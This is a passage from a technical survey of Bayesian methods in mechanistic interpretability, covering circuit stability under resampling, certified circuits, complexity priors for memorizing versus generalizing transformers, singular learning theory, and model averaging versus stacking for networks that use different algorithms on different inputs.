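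These averages hide large differences. Under the bootstrap, the verb task in GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time, while name completion in the two Llama models had average indices of only 0.39 and 0.34. The comparison between kinds of resampling also looks unreliable. On name completion, the circuits for the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs under the bootstrap, but on only 15% with newly generated data. The kind of resampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way.

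Changing the method had an even greater effect. In one comparison on the year task, Méloux and colleagues changed both how they combined scores across prompts and the value they substituted for removed edges. The resulting circuits had 10 and 28 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so the error rate gives little reason to prefer either. On name completion, two circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge, but both were wrong on 69% of inputs, so the comparison shows little more than that poor circuits can differ.

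They also counted how often each edge appeared in 330 circuits for GPT-2 small, which were found with many combinations of settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from the second-to-last MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit may vary across runs only because the samples are small, and even when it never varies, another circuit may fit equally well. If two circuits fit equally well and the search always breaks the tie in the same way, one will appear in 100% of the bootstrap runs, although with equal priors its posterior is only 50%. This is a reason to be cautious about their suggestion that the bootstrapped circuits are a "first approximation" of a posterior over graphs, an idea they propose to formalize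 with Bayesian structure learning.

### A guarantee against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* turns frequencies into a worst-case guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p_del, runs any circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the search includes a component in clearly more than a share τ of the runs, the method certifies that the component is in the circuit. If the search excludes it that often, the method certifies that it is out. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. The threshold τ is a share of runs, although the paper describes it as a requirement on "posterior mass".

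The guarantee covers any combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula holds because a run deletes all r substituted examples with probability p_del^r, and the search then uses the same data as it would have without the substitutions. The substitutions can therefore lower a component's vote share by at most 1 − p_del^r. With p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one substitution can reduce a share of 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Two could reduce it to 0.31, so r is 1.

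This argument shows only that the majority vote cannot change. A share of 0.55 is well below the threshold of 0.95, so the method could abstain on the altered dataset. The theorem is worded as if the certified decision could not change either.

For an image classifier, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were 52% smaller. For GPT-2 small on name completion, they matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges. A plain majority vote over the same runs did worse on images than the certified circuits, so both the averaging and the strict threshold helped. Because each example's scores were stored, 1,000 runs of the image search took only about 2.4 times as long as one.

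High image accuracy is limited evidence that a circuit recognises its class, because the test for each circuit uses only images of that class. A circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of unusually difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%, but some of that improvement could come from a bias towards the right label.

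The largest guarantees rely on very little data. *Certified Circuits* certifies a circuit for the year task against 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, using a deletion rate of 99%. At that rate, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of random draws keep none. A guarantee this large therefore mainly describes what the search returns when it has almost no prompts.

Even a perfect guarantee would cover only changes to the dataset. The search method and the ablation it uses stay fixed, so a wrong component can be certified if the method always favours it.

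### Bringing frequencies into a Bayesian analysis

Research on Bayesian networks offers a way to combine the two approaches. These networks are graphs whose edges show which variables directly depend on which, and they are not neural networks. In *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (2013) distinguish the chance that a feature of the graph is real from the support that a particular technique gives it. They use the bootstrap to estimate this support and test how well it predicts the chance that the feature is real.

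The tests used data generated from three networks with known edges and between 37 and 100 variables. Features with high bootstrap frequencies were rarely false, and most errors were omissions. However, the frequency needed for reliable results varied between networks. A cut-off of 0.8 worked well for one network but excluded most of the real features in another, where 0.65 already gave few false positives. The frequencies were therefore not calibrated probabilities.

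Friedman and colleagues then suggest using the bootstrap to produce candidates and Bayes' rule to weight them. If G is the set of graphs that the search returned, the probability of feature f is approximately

P(f | D) ≈ Σ P(g | D) f(g) / Σ P(g | D)

where both sums run over the graphs g in G, and f(g) is 1 if g has the feature and 0 otherwise. Resampling matters here because a single greedy search tends to produce very similar graphs, which would bias the estimate.

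The same procedure could work for circuits. A researcher would collect circuits from many settings, resampled datasets and search methods, remove duplicates, assign priors, and weight each circuit by how well it predicts the results of new ablations. In the earlier example, eight settings returned circuit 1 and two returned circuit 2. If removing duplicates leaves one copy of each circuit and they have equal priors, the posterior probability of e is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, instead of 0.31. Testing on new ablations avoids using the same data both to find the circuits and to weight them.

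*Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013) gives some idea of what the extra work might gain. It estimates posterior probabilities for features of the same 37-variable network and compares them with bootstrap frequencies. The posteriors separated real features from false ones better in most of the comparisons. The test favoured the Bayesian method because the data came from exactly the kind of network that the likelihood assumed, and no circuit yet has a likelihood that matches it this well.

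Computing the posterior was also difficult. The simplest sampler, which moves from graph to graph by small changes, often got stuck, so some features had a probability close to 1 in one run and close to 0 in another. Sampling over orderings of the variables solved the problem, but it would not help with circuits because a transformer's layers already have a fixed order.

Resampling can also make a posterior less overconfident. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) consider the case where every model on the list is wrong and two of them fit equally well. They prove that with enough data, the posterior tends to put nearly all its probability on one of the two, chosen by chance, rather than about half on each as one might expect. Circuits are simplifications, so this problem could easily arise with them.

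Huggins and Miller's remedy, BayesBag, computes a full posterior on each of about 100 bootstrapped datasets and averages the posteriors. If each resampled dataset is much smaller than the original, though not too small, the averaged probability of each of two equally good models approaches one half. They recommend a default size of N^0.95, which is about 700 examples when N is 1,000. BayesBag still needs a prior and a likelihood.

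A researcher could also treat the frequency as data. Suppose that 60% of the edges that belong to a circuit have an s(e) above 0.9, but only 2% of other edges do (these figures are invented). A score above 0.9 then gives a Bayes factor of 30 in favour of the edge belonging to the circuit. If one edge in 100 belongs to the circuit, the posterior probability is about 0.23, far below the score. The researcher would have to estimate the two percentages from networks whose circuits are already known, and they might not hold for a language model.

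## Priors over algorithms: transformers that memorize or generalize

Most work on circuits either omits the prior or makes it uniform. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) instead give algorithms with shorter code a higher prior probability. They trained small transformers to learn from their prompts and derived posterior odds for two algorithms that might describe the resulting networks. They conditioned this posterior on the networks' training examples, not on the results of ablations.

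### Three tasks and two predictors

In-context learning means using the prompt to improve a model's predictions without changing its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations can often translate a fourth.

Wurgaft and colleagues drew D tasks at random from a wide distribution, with D between 4 and 4,096, and trained transformers on sequences from those tasks. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls. The network sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next colour. In the regression problem, each task is a hidden set of coefficients. The network sees inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In the classification problem, each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees several noisy labelled items, then labels a new noisy copy of one of them.

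The hypotheses are two ideal strategies. The memorizing predictor, M, stores the D training tasks and uses the sequence to infer which one it comes from. The generalizing predictor, G, stores only the distribution that the tasks came from, so it works equally well on tasks outside the training set.

| Problem | Memorizing predictor (M) | Generalizing predictor (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well each fits the balls so far | Counts the colours so far and adds one to each count |
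| Regression | Averages the training coefficients, weighted in the same way | Estimates new coefficients by ridge regression |
| Classification | Matches the new item to stored items and ignores the rest of the sequence | Copies the label of the most similar items in the sequence |

Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the rest blue. After three red balls, M gives another red a probability of 0.89 and G gives it 0.80. Their predictions differ more on a new urn with 50% red balls. After 50 red and 50 blue balls, G gives red a probability of 0.5. M assigns almost all its posterior probability to the 20% urn, so it gives red a probability of about 0.2.

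With few training tasks, the transformers come to behave like M, and with many they behave like G. With an intermediate number, they first behave like G and later like M, losing their ability to handle new tasks. Their early G-like behavior is puzzling because M nearly always predicts the training sequences better than G does.

### The posterior odds, term by term

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this pattern with Bayes' rule in its odds form, using the training data S as the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the posterior odds are the sum of a prior term and a likelihood term. For the prior, they use

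P(Q) ∝ 2^(−K(Q)^β)

where Q is either predictor and K(Q) is its complexity in bits. Ideally, K would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries out Q, but no procedure can compute that in general. They therefore wrote each predictor in Python, stripped out the comments, added any stored numbers it needs, compressed the result with four programs and took the smallest size. M's code grows with D because it includes a table of all the training tasks, while G needs no table. The exponent β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, each extra bit halves the prior probability.

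The likelihood comes from the training loss. If L_M and L_G are the two predictors' average negative log-probabilities per example, then N training examples give a log Bayes factor of N(L_G − L_M). An ideal Bayesian would use this value, but neural networks learn less from each example. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also discount the likelihood, by replacing N with a smaller effective number of examples.

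To find that number, they assume that the network's loss at step n exceeds its final value by A/n^α, a common pattern in neural network training. The excess summed over N steps is roughly proportional to N^(1−α), and dividing it by a predictor's loss gives an effective number of γN^(1−α). The derivation is loose because the formula uses the same γ for M and G, although γ should differ between them because their losses differ. If α were 0.5, training for 100 times as long would provide only ten times as much evidence.

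Putting the two terms together gives

ln [P(M | S) / P(G | S)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here ΔL is L_G − L_M, and ΔK^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), a difference of powers. If w is the posterior probability of M that corresponds to these odds, the predicted output of the network is

w × M's prediction + (1 − w) × G's prediction

This is Bayesian model averaging over two algorithms. Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and G gets most of the weight. M's lower loss then counts for more and more until the two terms are equal, at

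N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks lengthens M's code and so delays the switch. With an α of 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK^β to ΔL would quadruple the time until the switch. In the urn networks, the switching time grew faster than the number of tasks, but the last two switches that Wurgaft and colleagues observed did not match the predicted times.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues chose α, β and γ to make the formula's predictions match the transformers' outputs. They did this for 72 maps, each covering many points in 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the rest for validation.

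The fit is close. The mean R² was 0.97 for regression, the mean agreement with the network was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. The weight w also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a direct measure, not used in the fitting, of where the network's outputs lay between those of M and G. For many of the maps, fitting a separate weight for each combination of N and D would have taken over 900 parameters instead of three.

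The fit is weaker evidence for the prior itself. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated β from the same outputs that the formula is meant to explain, so they did not fix the strength of the prior in advance. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily. The best value of β fell as the networks' MLPs became wider, so the same pair of programs had different prior odds in different networks.

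In three of the classification maps, predictions based on code length were wrong when there were few tasks. The two programs compressed to about the same size, yet the networks strongly tended to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's code by five in those maps, which mostly solved the problem.

The formula also leaves out the earliest part of training, when the networks resemble neither predictor. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards M before reaching it, whereas the posterior probability of M should approach 1. The validation used only sequences from the training tasks, although M and G can differ much more on new tasks.

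Two candidates are enough for these networks but may be too few for a language model. The formula for M and G would divide a total weight of 1 between them even if the network followed neither. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pretrained models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces visible symbols. Across 75 versions of the problem, no single type of algorithm always matched the models' predictions, and three types remained plausible. They proved that a transformer could carry out any of the three, so they had to intervene on the models' activations to investigate which one a model uses. They found that some early layers contain information about an algorithm that later layers bypass.

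### Whose uncertainty the weights describe

The weight w describes a mixture attributed to the network, though it resembles a researcher's degree of belief. Suppose M gives red a probability of 0.9, G gives it 0.5, and w is 0.5. The formula predicts that the network will output 0.7. A researcher who thinks the network is equally likely to follow M or G would also get an average of 0.7, but would expect to see either 0.9 or 0.5. An output of 0.7 would count against both of this researcher's hypotheses.

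As with any mixture, more measurements of the network would only make the estimate of w more precise, so calibration doesn't apply to w directly. Instead, w should match the measured position of the outputs between M and G, and it does.

A researcher's posterior would need to include other hypotheses, such as "the network computes both predictions in separate circuits and blends them" and "a single circuit computes an intermediate prediction". Both could produce the same outputs, and Wurgaft and colleagues didn't intervene on the networks' internal activations, so their data give a Bayes factor of about 1 between these two hypotheses.

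### What interventions found inside

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind this kind of behaviour. They trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A network can memorize the training chains or generalize to new ones, and in either case it can use only the frequency of each state or also which states follow which. They traced a circuit for each of these four strategies by mean-ablating one edge at a time.

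The better of the two generalizing strategies relies on an induction head. The first attention layer records, at each position, which state came before. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up which states followed them. The better of the two memorizing strategies uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence, and uses the average, or task vector, to retrieve the probabilities of a stored chain.

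They then took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network switched to the first chain's probabilities, as the memorizing hypothesis predicts for this interchange intervention. In these networks, memorizing and generalizing therefore differ in mechanism as well as in output.

However, a network can behave like G without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with only the parts of a task recognition head, and it generalized about as well as the ideal predictor when trained on enough chains with a large enough task vector. They also made an induction head impossible in the full transformer by forcing its second attention layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence. All four strategies still appeared when the network's internal vectors had about 100 dimensions, one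 for each possible pair of states. In Wurgaft and colleagues' terms, w would be 0 for a generalizing network with or without an induction head.

The interventions on training are harder to reconcile with a prior based on code length. With about 94 chains, some networks developed an induction head and others had not after 50,000 steps, although they differed only in their random seeds. The formula would give them all the same odds. Slowing only the learning of the induction head, with the architecture unchanged, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for networks to generalize. Speeding up memorization, by giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain, raised that number tenfold.

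Gibson and colleagues conclude that this boundary depends on which circuit forms first, since its early lead suppresses the other circuit's learning. Posterior odds do not depend on which hypothesis a learner reaches first, so a prior for these networks has to include learning speed, for which short code is at best a proxy. Extrapolating from smaller numbers of chains, Gibson and colleagues also estimate a second boundary at about 7,000 chains, above which the network would never memorize, probably because it cannot store and retrieve that many.

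Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, return to the urn problem and predict when each strategy appears without using code lengths or fitted parameters. To behave like M, a learner has to estimate the proportions in every urn. With m colours this means D(m − 1) numbers. After N sequences of T balls, even an ideal learner's loss exceeds M's by about

D(m − 1) / (2NT)

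The learner can therefore use M once it has seen more than about Dm balls. With 512 urns, 32 colours and 128 balls per sequence, that takes about 128 sequences. G follows the same rule for any number of urns, so the amount of data needed to learn it does not depend on D. The transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained followed both scales closely.

They describe Wurgaft and colleagues' framework as phenomenological because it assumes a simplicity bias and a power law instead of deriving them. But their own theory concerns the size of the training set and doesn't cover the course of a training run. They conclude that a network must lose its ability to generalize as the data grow, unless something constrains the network. The capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues suspect would be such a constraint.

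### Uniform and sparse priors

Setting the complexity term to zero gives M and G equal priors. M would then be ahead from the first example, so no network should generalize first. A uniform prior is therefore a poor description of what these networks learn, though it could still suit a researcher with no information about training. For circuits, it also has the earlier problems of implying that half of all components take part on average and favouring whichever mechanism has the most versions.

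A sparse prior favours hypotheses with fewer parts. Under the prior that is uniform over sizes, adding one edge to a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges divides its prior probability by about 161. Such a strong preference is reasonable only if the researcher has reason to expect that few edges matter.

Sparsity counts components or edges, so it also doesn't measure how much information the components store. In a two-layer transformer, an induction head and a task recognition head can use many of the same components. But each chain has 90 free probabilities, so a network that memorizes 94 chains has to encode 8,460 numbers that an induction head doesn't need.

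### Priors from description length

A description-length prior can penalize both the parts and their contents, because every hypothesis has to be written out in full. It gives a hypothesis described in k bits a weight of 2^(−k). These weights add up to no more than 1 if no description is the beginning of another. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that this condition allows at most 2^k predictors with descriptions of k bits or fewer. Because there are few short descriptions, a short hypothesis that fits the data is less likely to do so by luck than a long one.

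Suppose, for illustration, that hypothesis B takes 20 more bits to describe than hypothesis A. The prior odds are then 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, to 1 in favour of A. If each test result favours B by 9 to 1, as in the two-head example, six independent results favour B by about 531,000 to 1, which is not enough to overcome the prior. A seventh raises this to 4.8 million to 1, making the posterior odds about 4.6 to 1 in favour of B. Running one ablation on seven similar prompts would not count as seven independent results.

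Length gaps between real programs are far larger than 20 bits. A gap of 100 bytes is 800 bits, which would take 253 such results to overturn. The choice of β therefore matters a lot. If the two programs are 2,000 and 1,200 bits long, setting β to 0.5 shrinks the gap from 800 bits to about 10, and four results are enough to overturn it.

A researcher can estimate the exchange rate between bits and evidence. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula for the hypotheses that a language model might form about a structure described in its prompt. The starting log-odds of each hypothesis fall with its complexity, and the size of this penalty is fitted to the model's accuracy as the prompt gets longer. A penalty above zero would be evidence that the model favours simple structures. Like β, the fitted penalty would describe the model's preferences, which a researcher need not share when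 assigning probabilities to the model's mechanisms.

### What training tends to find

A researcher could base the prior for a trained network on other networks trained in the same way. If 40 out of 64 earlier networks had developed an induction head (invented figures), the prior for the next one would be about 0.62. Unlike code length, this number is a frequency, so researchers can check it against further training runs and calibrate the prior. But this requires training many networks and identifying the mechanism in each, which is impractical for a large language model.

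Singular learning theory might make it possible to predict such frequencies. The theory describes Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same output, as they do in neural networks. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use its formula for the posterior odds between two solutions, A and B, after n training examples:

ln (odds of A to B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

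L is the loss of each solution and λ is its local learning coefficient. λ is defined so that the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2, and it is lower if many changes to the weights don't affect the loss. A solution with a lower λ takes up more of the space of possible weights.

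When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable. Two examples with invented figures show the effect of λ. With 10,000 examples and a λ difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1, ignoring the smaller terms. If the more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10, the simpler one remains more probable until about 9,100 examples. The formula can therefore also produce a switch from a simple solution to a complex one. Its penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, whereas the complexity term for M and G is fixed.

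Wang and Murfet tested the idea on transformers that classify strings of brackets. One algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both are correct on all the training data but disagree about a string such as ")(". They changed the share of networks that used each algorithm by reweighting the training examples to raise the λ of one solution. A prior of this kind depends on the training data as well as on the algorithms.

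The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, so it applies to ordinary training only if training finds the solutions this posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet note is only a hypothesis. The formula also leaves out smaller terms. According to *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the same theory to a posterior over the codes of programs, some of these terms are expected to be significant.

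Learning coefficients and description lengths are related. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), classical description-length theory assumes that each distribution corresponds to one setting of the weights, which is false for neural networks, and the paper uses singular learning theory to extend it. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, start from the prior that weights every program by 2^(−length). For data from a suitable statistical model, they prove that the code length under this prior is at most

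nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a constant

where L is the best loss the model achieves on the data and m is a second geometric quantity. The constant includes the cost of describing the model itself. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't make λ and program length interchangeable.

### From weights to mechanisms

Researchers who analyse a trained network already know its weights, so a posterior over weights describes other networks that training might have produced. To turn it into a prior over mechanisms, they would have to sort the possible weight settings by mechanism and add up the probability in each group. That sorting is the problem interpretability researchers are trying to solve. If two explanations fit the same weights equally well, those weights belong to both groups, and the posterior over weights gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

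Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested how closely geometric and mechanistic descriptions of a network agree. They used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 saved checkpoints from its training. For all 144 attention heads and MLPs, they measured how steeply the loss rises when the component's weights move, and compared changes in this steepness with changes in the effect of interventions on the component. The median partial rank correlation between adjacent checkpoints was 0.51, and much of it reflected a trend shared by the whole model. They say that geometry may help show when and where a mechanism forms, but can't by itself identify the computation.

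### Objections to favouring short code

One objection is that code length depends on the programming language. But by a well-known theorem, the shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. This answers the objection well when the gap in complexity is large. M's table of tasks gets longer as D grows in any ordinary language, so the prediction that more tasks favour G doesn't depend on Python.

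The theorem is little help in comparing two short algorithms, because the translator may be longer than the difference in their lengths. The three maps that needed a correction by hand are an example. A small lookup table and a copying rule take about the same amount of Python, but the table was apparently much easier for the transformers to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues left the PyTorch library out of their code sizes because both predictors use the same operations from it, but they acknowledge that some of these operations may be simpler than others for a transformer. A researcher could instead describe hypotheses in terms of attention and MLP operations, or report the posterior under several languages. If the favoured hypothesis changes with the language, the data are not enough to choose between the hypotheses.

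Another objection is that networks need not be simple. Gradient descent doesn't explicitly minimize program length, and GPT-2 small contains backup heads that a programmer aiming for brevity would leave out. But some preference for short hypotheses is mathematically unavoidable when the list of hypotheses is infinite, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so must become small as descriptions get longer. This doesn't require the probability to halve with every added bit, and it doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses is more probable. The fitted values of β suggest that small transformers do have a preference for simplicity, though one much weaker than halving with every bit. The training experiments of Gibson and colleagues suggest that part of this preference may be for whatever forms quickly.

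A researcher should also avoid penalizing complexity twice. Wurgaft and colleagues' M contains the proportions of every urn from the start, and the prior penalizes it for that complexity. Cagnetta and Christensen's ideal learner starts without the proportions and averages over all possible values, so the penalty enters through the likelihood, because its predictions are worse until it has seen enough balls. Similarly, a hypothesis about a circuit may have adjustable quantities, such as an unknown error rate. If the likelihood already averages over their possible values, adding their code length to the prior would penalize the hypothesis again.

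## Different algorithms for different inputs in GPT-2 small

A network may follow one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest, in which case no single algorithm describes it. Pîslar and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model on two small tasks, wrote down candidate algorithms, and assigned each input to a candidate that described how the model handled it. They don't use priors, likelihoods or posteriors, but their networks are a good test case for Bayesian model averaging, which can go badly wrong when two candidates are each correct for only some of the inputs.

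### Where the network keeps a sum

In the addition task, X, Y and Z each run from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 inputs. The fine-tuned model gets all of them right. The candidates differ in what the intermediate variable P holds. Besides X + Y and Y + Z, P could hold X + Z, any one of the three numbers, or the whole sum.

Testing a candidate requires finding where the network stores P. Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a set of directions in the activations instead of particular neurons. At each layer, the activations for the six tokens of an input such as "2+3+4=" form a list of 4,608 numbers. The search rotates the space of these lists and picks up to 256 of the new coordinates to represent P. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swapping those coordinates between two inputs produces the output the candidate predicts. This match between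 P and part of the network is called an alignment.

Up to layer 4, the search could locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, it could locate only the whole sum. In between, the interchange intervention accuracy of the other candidates fell gradually, with X + Y and Z scoring highest. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the direction of attention in GPT-2. When processing Y, the model can attend back to X but not ahead to Z.

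A high score for X + Y doesn't prove that the network has added the two numbers. If the chosen coordinates hold X and Y separately, a swap replaces both, and the output changes as the X + Y candidate predicts. The whole-sum candidate scored perfectly at every layer for the same reason, even at layers where the network had not yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues call this candidate the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps.

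Some of the candidates can also be true together. A layer that holds X + Y in one place and Z in another fits both the X + Y candidate and the Z candidate. Before using Bayes' rule, a researcher would have to rewrite the list as mutually exclusive descriptions of the whole layer.

### Assigning inputs to candidates

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the intermediate scores that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The scores alone don't establish this, because a layer that represented X + Y imprecisely for every input could also produce them. The pattern of failures is more informative. For each candidate, they drew a graph with one node per input and scored each pair of inputs 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps between them came out as predicted.

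A greedy procedure then divides up the inputs. For each candidate, it ranks the inputs by how well they are connected and adds them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its candidate and repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial candidate.

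In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations such as X with X + Y covered more inputs than either candidate alone when the threshold was 0.9 or higher, but not when it was 0.8.

The other task has 64 inputs. Each joins two truth values, X and Y, with "and" or "or", and has an optional "not" before each value and another before the whole bracket. At layer 10, with a threshold of 1, single candidates covered at most 50% of the inputs. Combining the value of X with its value after its own "not" covered 75%. Combining X's optional "not" with the value of X after both that "not" and the outer one covered 88%.

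The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping X between any two of these changes nothing, so the candidate always predicts the original answer, and coordinates with no effect on the network would pass every such test. By hand count, such coordinates can cover up to 50% of the inputs for one of these candidates and up to 75% for two. Only the 88% result exceeds that. This is less of a problem for the addition task, where they could cover at most 10% of the inputs for each candidate.

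The coverage figures have other weaknesses. Each alignment for the logic task was trained on 4,096 swaps, which is also the number of ordered pairs of 64 inputs, so training probably included many of the swaps used for scoring. The procedure also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, so if two groups each contain half the inputs, about half of all possible swaps go untested.

Even if the groups are real, they may not correspond to different algorithms. X, its value after one "not", and its value after two are successive stages of one calculation. The network may use the same algorithm on every input and be further along on some of them by layer 10.

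In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a network seemed to compute two groups of inputs differently, but the proposed algorithm was missing a variable. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the prompt. One alignment for the final answer had an accuracy of about 0.78. It worked well for swaps between inputs where "A and B" was false, because the answer is then C. It also worked for swaps between inputs where "A and B" was true, but mostly failed for swaps between the two groups. Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and the search located it almost perfectly elsewhere in the network.

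They also trained a classifier that successfully predicted which group unseen inputs belong to. Pîslar and colleagues didn't train one, so their assignments cover only the inputs they listed.

### Averaging settles on one candidate

Suppose a network adds X and Y first on 70% of inputs, and Y and Z first on the others. A researcher runs 100 swaps on which the two candidates disagree, and 70 come out as X + Y predicts. Under each candidate, its own prediction has a probability of 0.9 and the other's has 0.1 (these figures are invented). Each result then shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and 40 more results favor X + Y than Y + Z, so even prior odds become about 10³⁸ to 1. Model averaging then gives a probability of 0.90 that the next swap will come out as X + Y predicts. The true probability is 0.70, and more data would not correct the error.

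Bayes' rule is working correctly here. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls averaging "soft model selection" because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data. The weights are spread out only while there are too few data to show which one. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. A vote among the circles classifies every point correctly, but averaging eventually puts all its weight on the single best circle, so its accuracy falls as the data grow. This happens even if the hypotheses' error rates are as close as 20% and 19.99%.

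Minka's remedy is to add combinations to the list as separate hypotheses. Under one combination in the invented example, each input follows X + Y with some unknown probability. With an even prior on that probability, the formula used earlier for an unknown error rate gives a Bayes factor of about 540,000 over pure X + Y, and the prediction for the next swap becomes 0.70.

A more detailed combination specifies which inputs follow which algorithm, such as "X + Y first when X is at most 7". If that rule is right about every input, its Bayes factor over pure X + Y is 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸. But the prior must account for the number of possible rules. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 inputs between two algorithms, so a uniform prior would give each a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A short rule should get a higher prior than an arbitrary list of inputs, for the same reasons that algorithms with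 short descriptions should.

### Weights chosen for prediction

Stacking is another remedy. It chooses the weights that would have predicted the data best, without treating them as probabilities that a hypothesis is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, select weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1 and maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

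Here yᵢ is one observation, y₋ᵢ is all the others, and Mₖ is the k-th model. Each model therefore predicts every observation using only the others.

| Method | Weight on X + Y | Predicted chance of an X + Y result |
|---|---|---|
| Model averaging over the two candidates | Almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Stacking the two candidates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Unknown share, added to the list | None | 0.70 |
| Correct rule, added to the list | Depends on the input | 0.90 or 0.10 |

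The network uses X + Y on 70% of inputs, but the stacking weight is 0.75 because it compensates for the 10% error rate that each candidate allows (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70). The weight is neither a degree of belief nor the share of inputs.

Stacking also avoids the problem of near-copies in lists of circuits. In theory, adding an exact duplicate of a model leaves the stacked prediction unchanged, so no one has to group the circuits first.

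With one set of weights for all inputs, we still can't tell which inputs use which algorithm. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights vary with the input. Estimating them separately for each kind of input tends to overfit, so the method pulls them towards a shared average, most strongly where data are scarce. Applied to the addition network, it could estimate how the weight on X + Y changes with the size of X. It would also give a prediction for untested inputs, which Pîslar and colleagues' greedy lists do not.

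### When no candidate is true

Statisticians distinguish three cases. In the M-closed case, the true model is on the list of candidate models. In the M-complete case, the true model could in principle be used but is left off the list because it is too hard to compute with or explain. In the M-open case, no one can write the true model down. Bayesian model averaging suits the M-closed case. In the other two, it eventually puts all its weight on the listed model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

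Yao, Vehtari and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, model averaging converges to the curve centred on 3. Stacking retains a mixture of curves and predicts better, although no mixture of the eight matches the true curve exactly.

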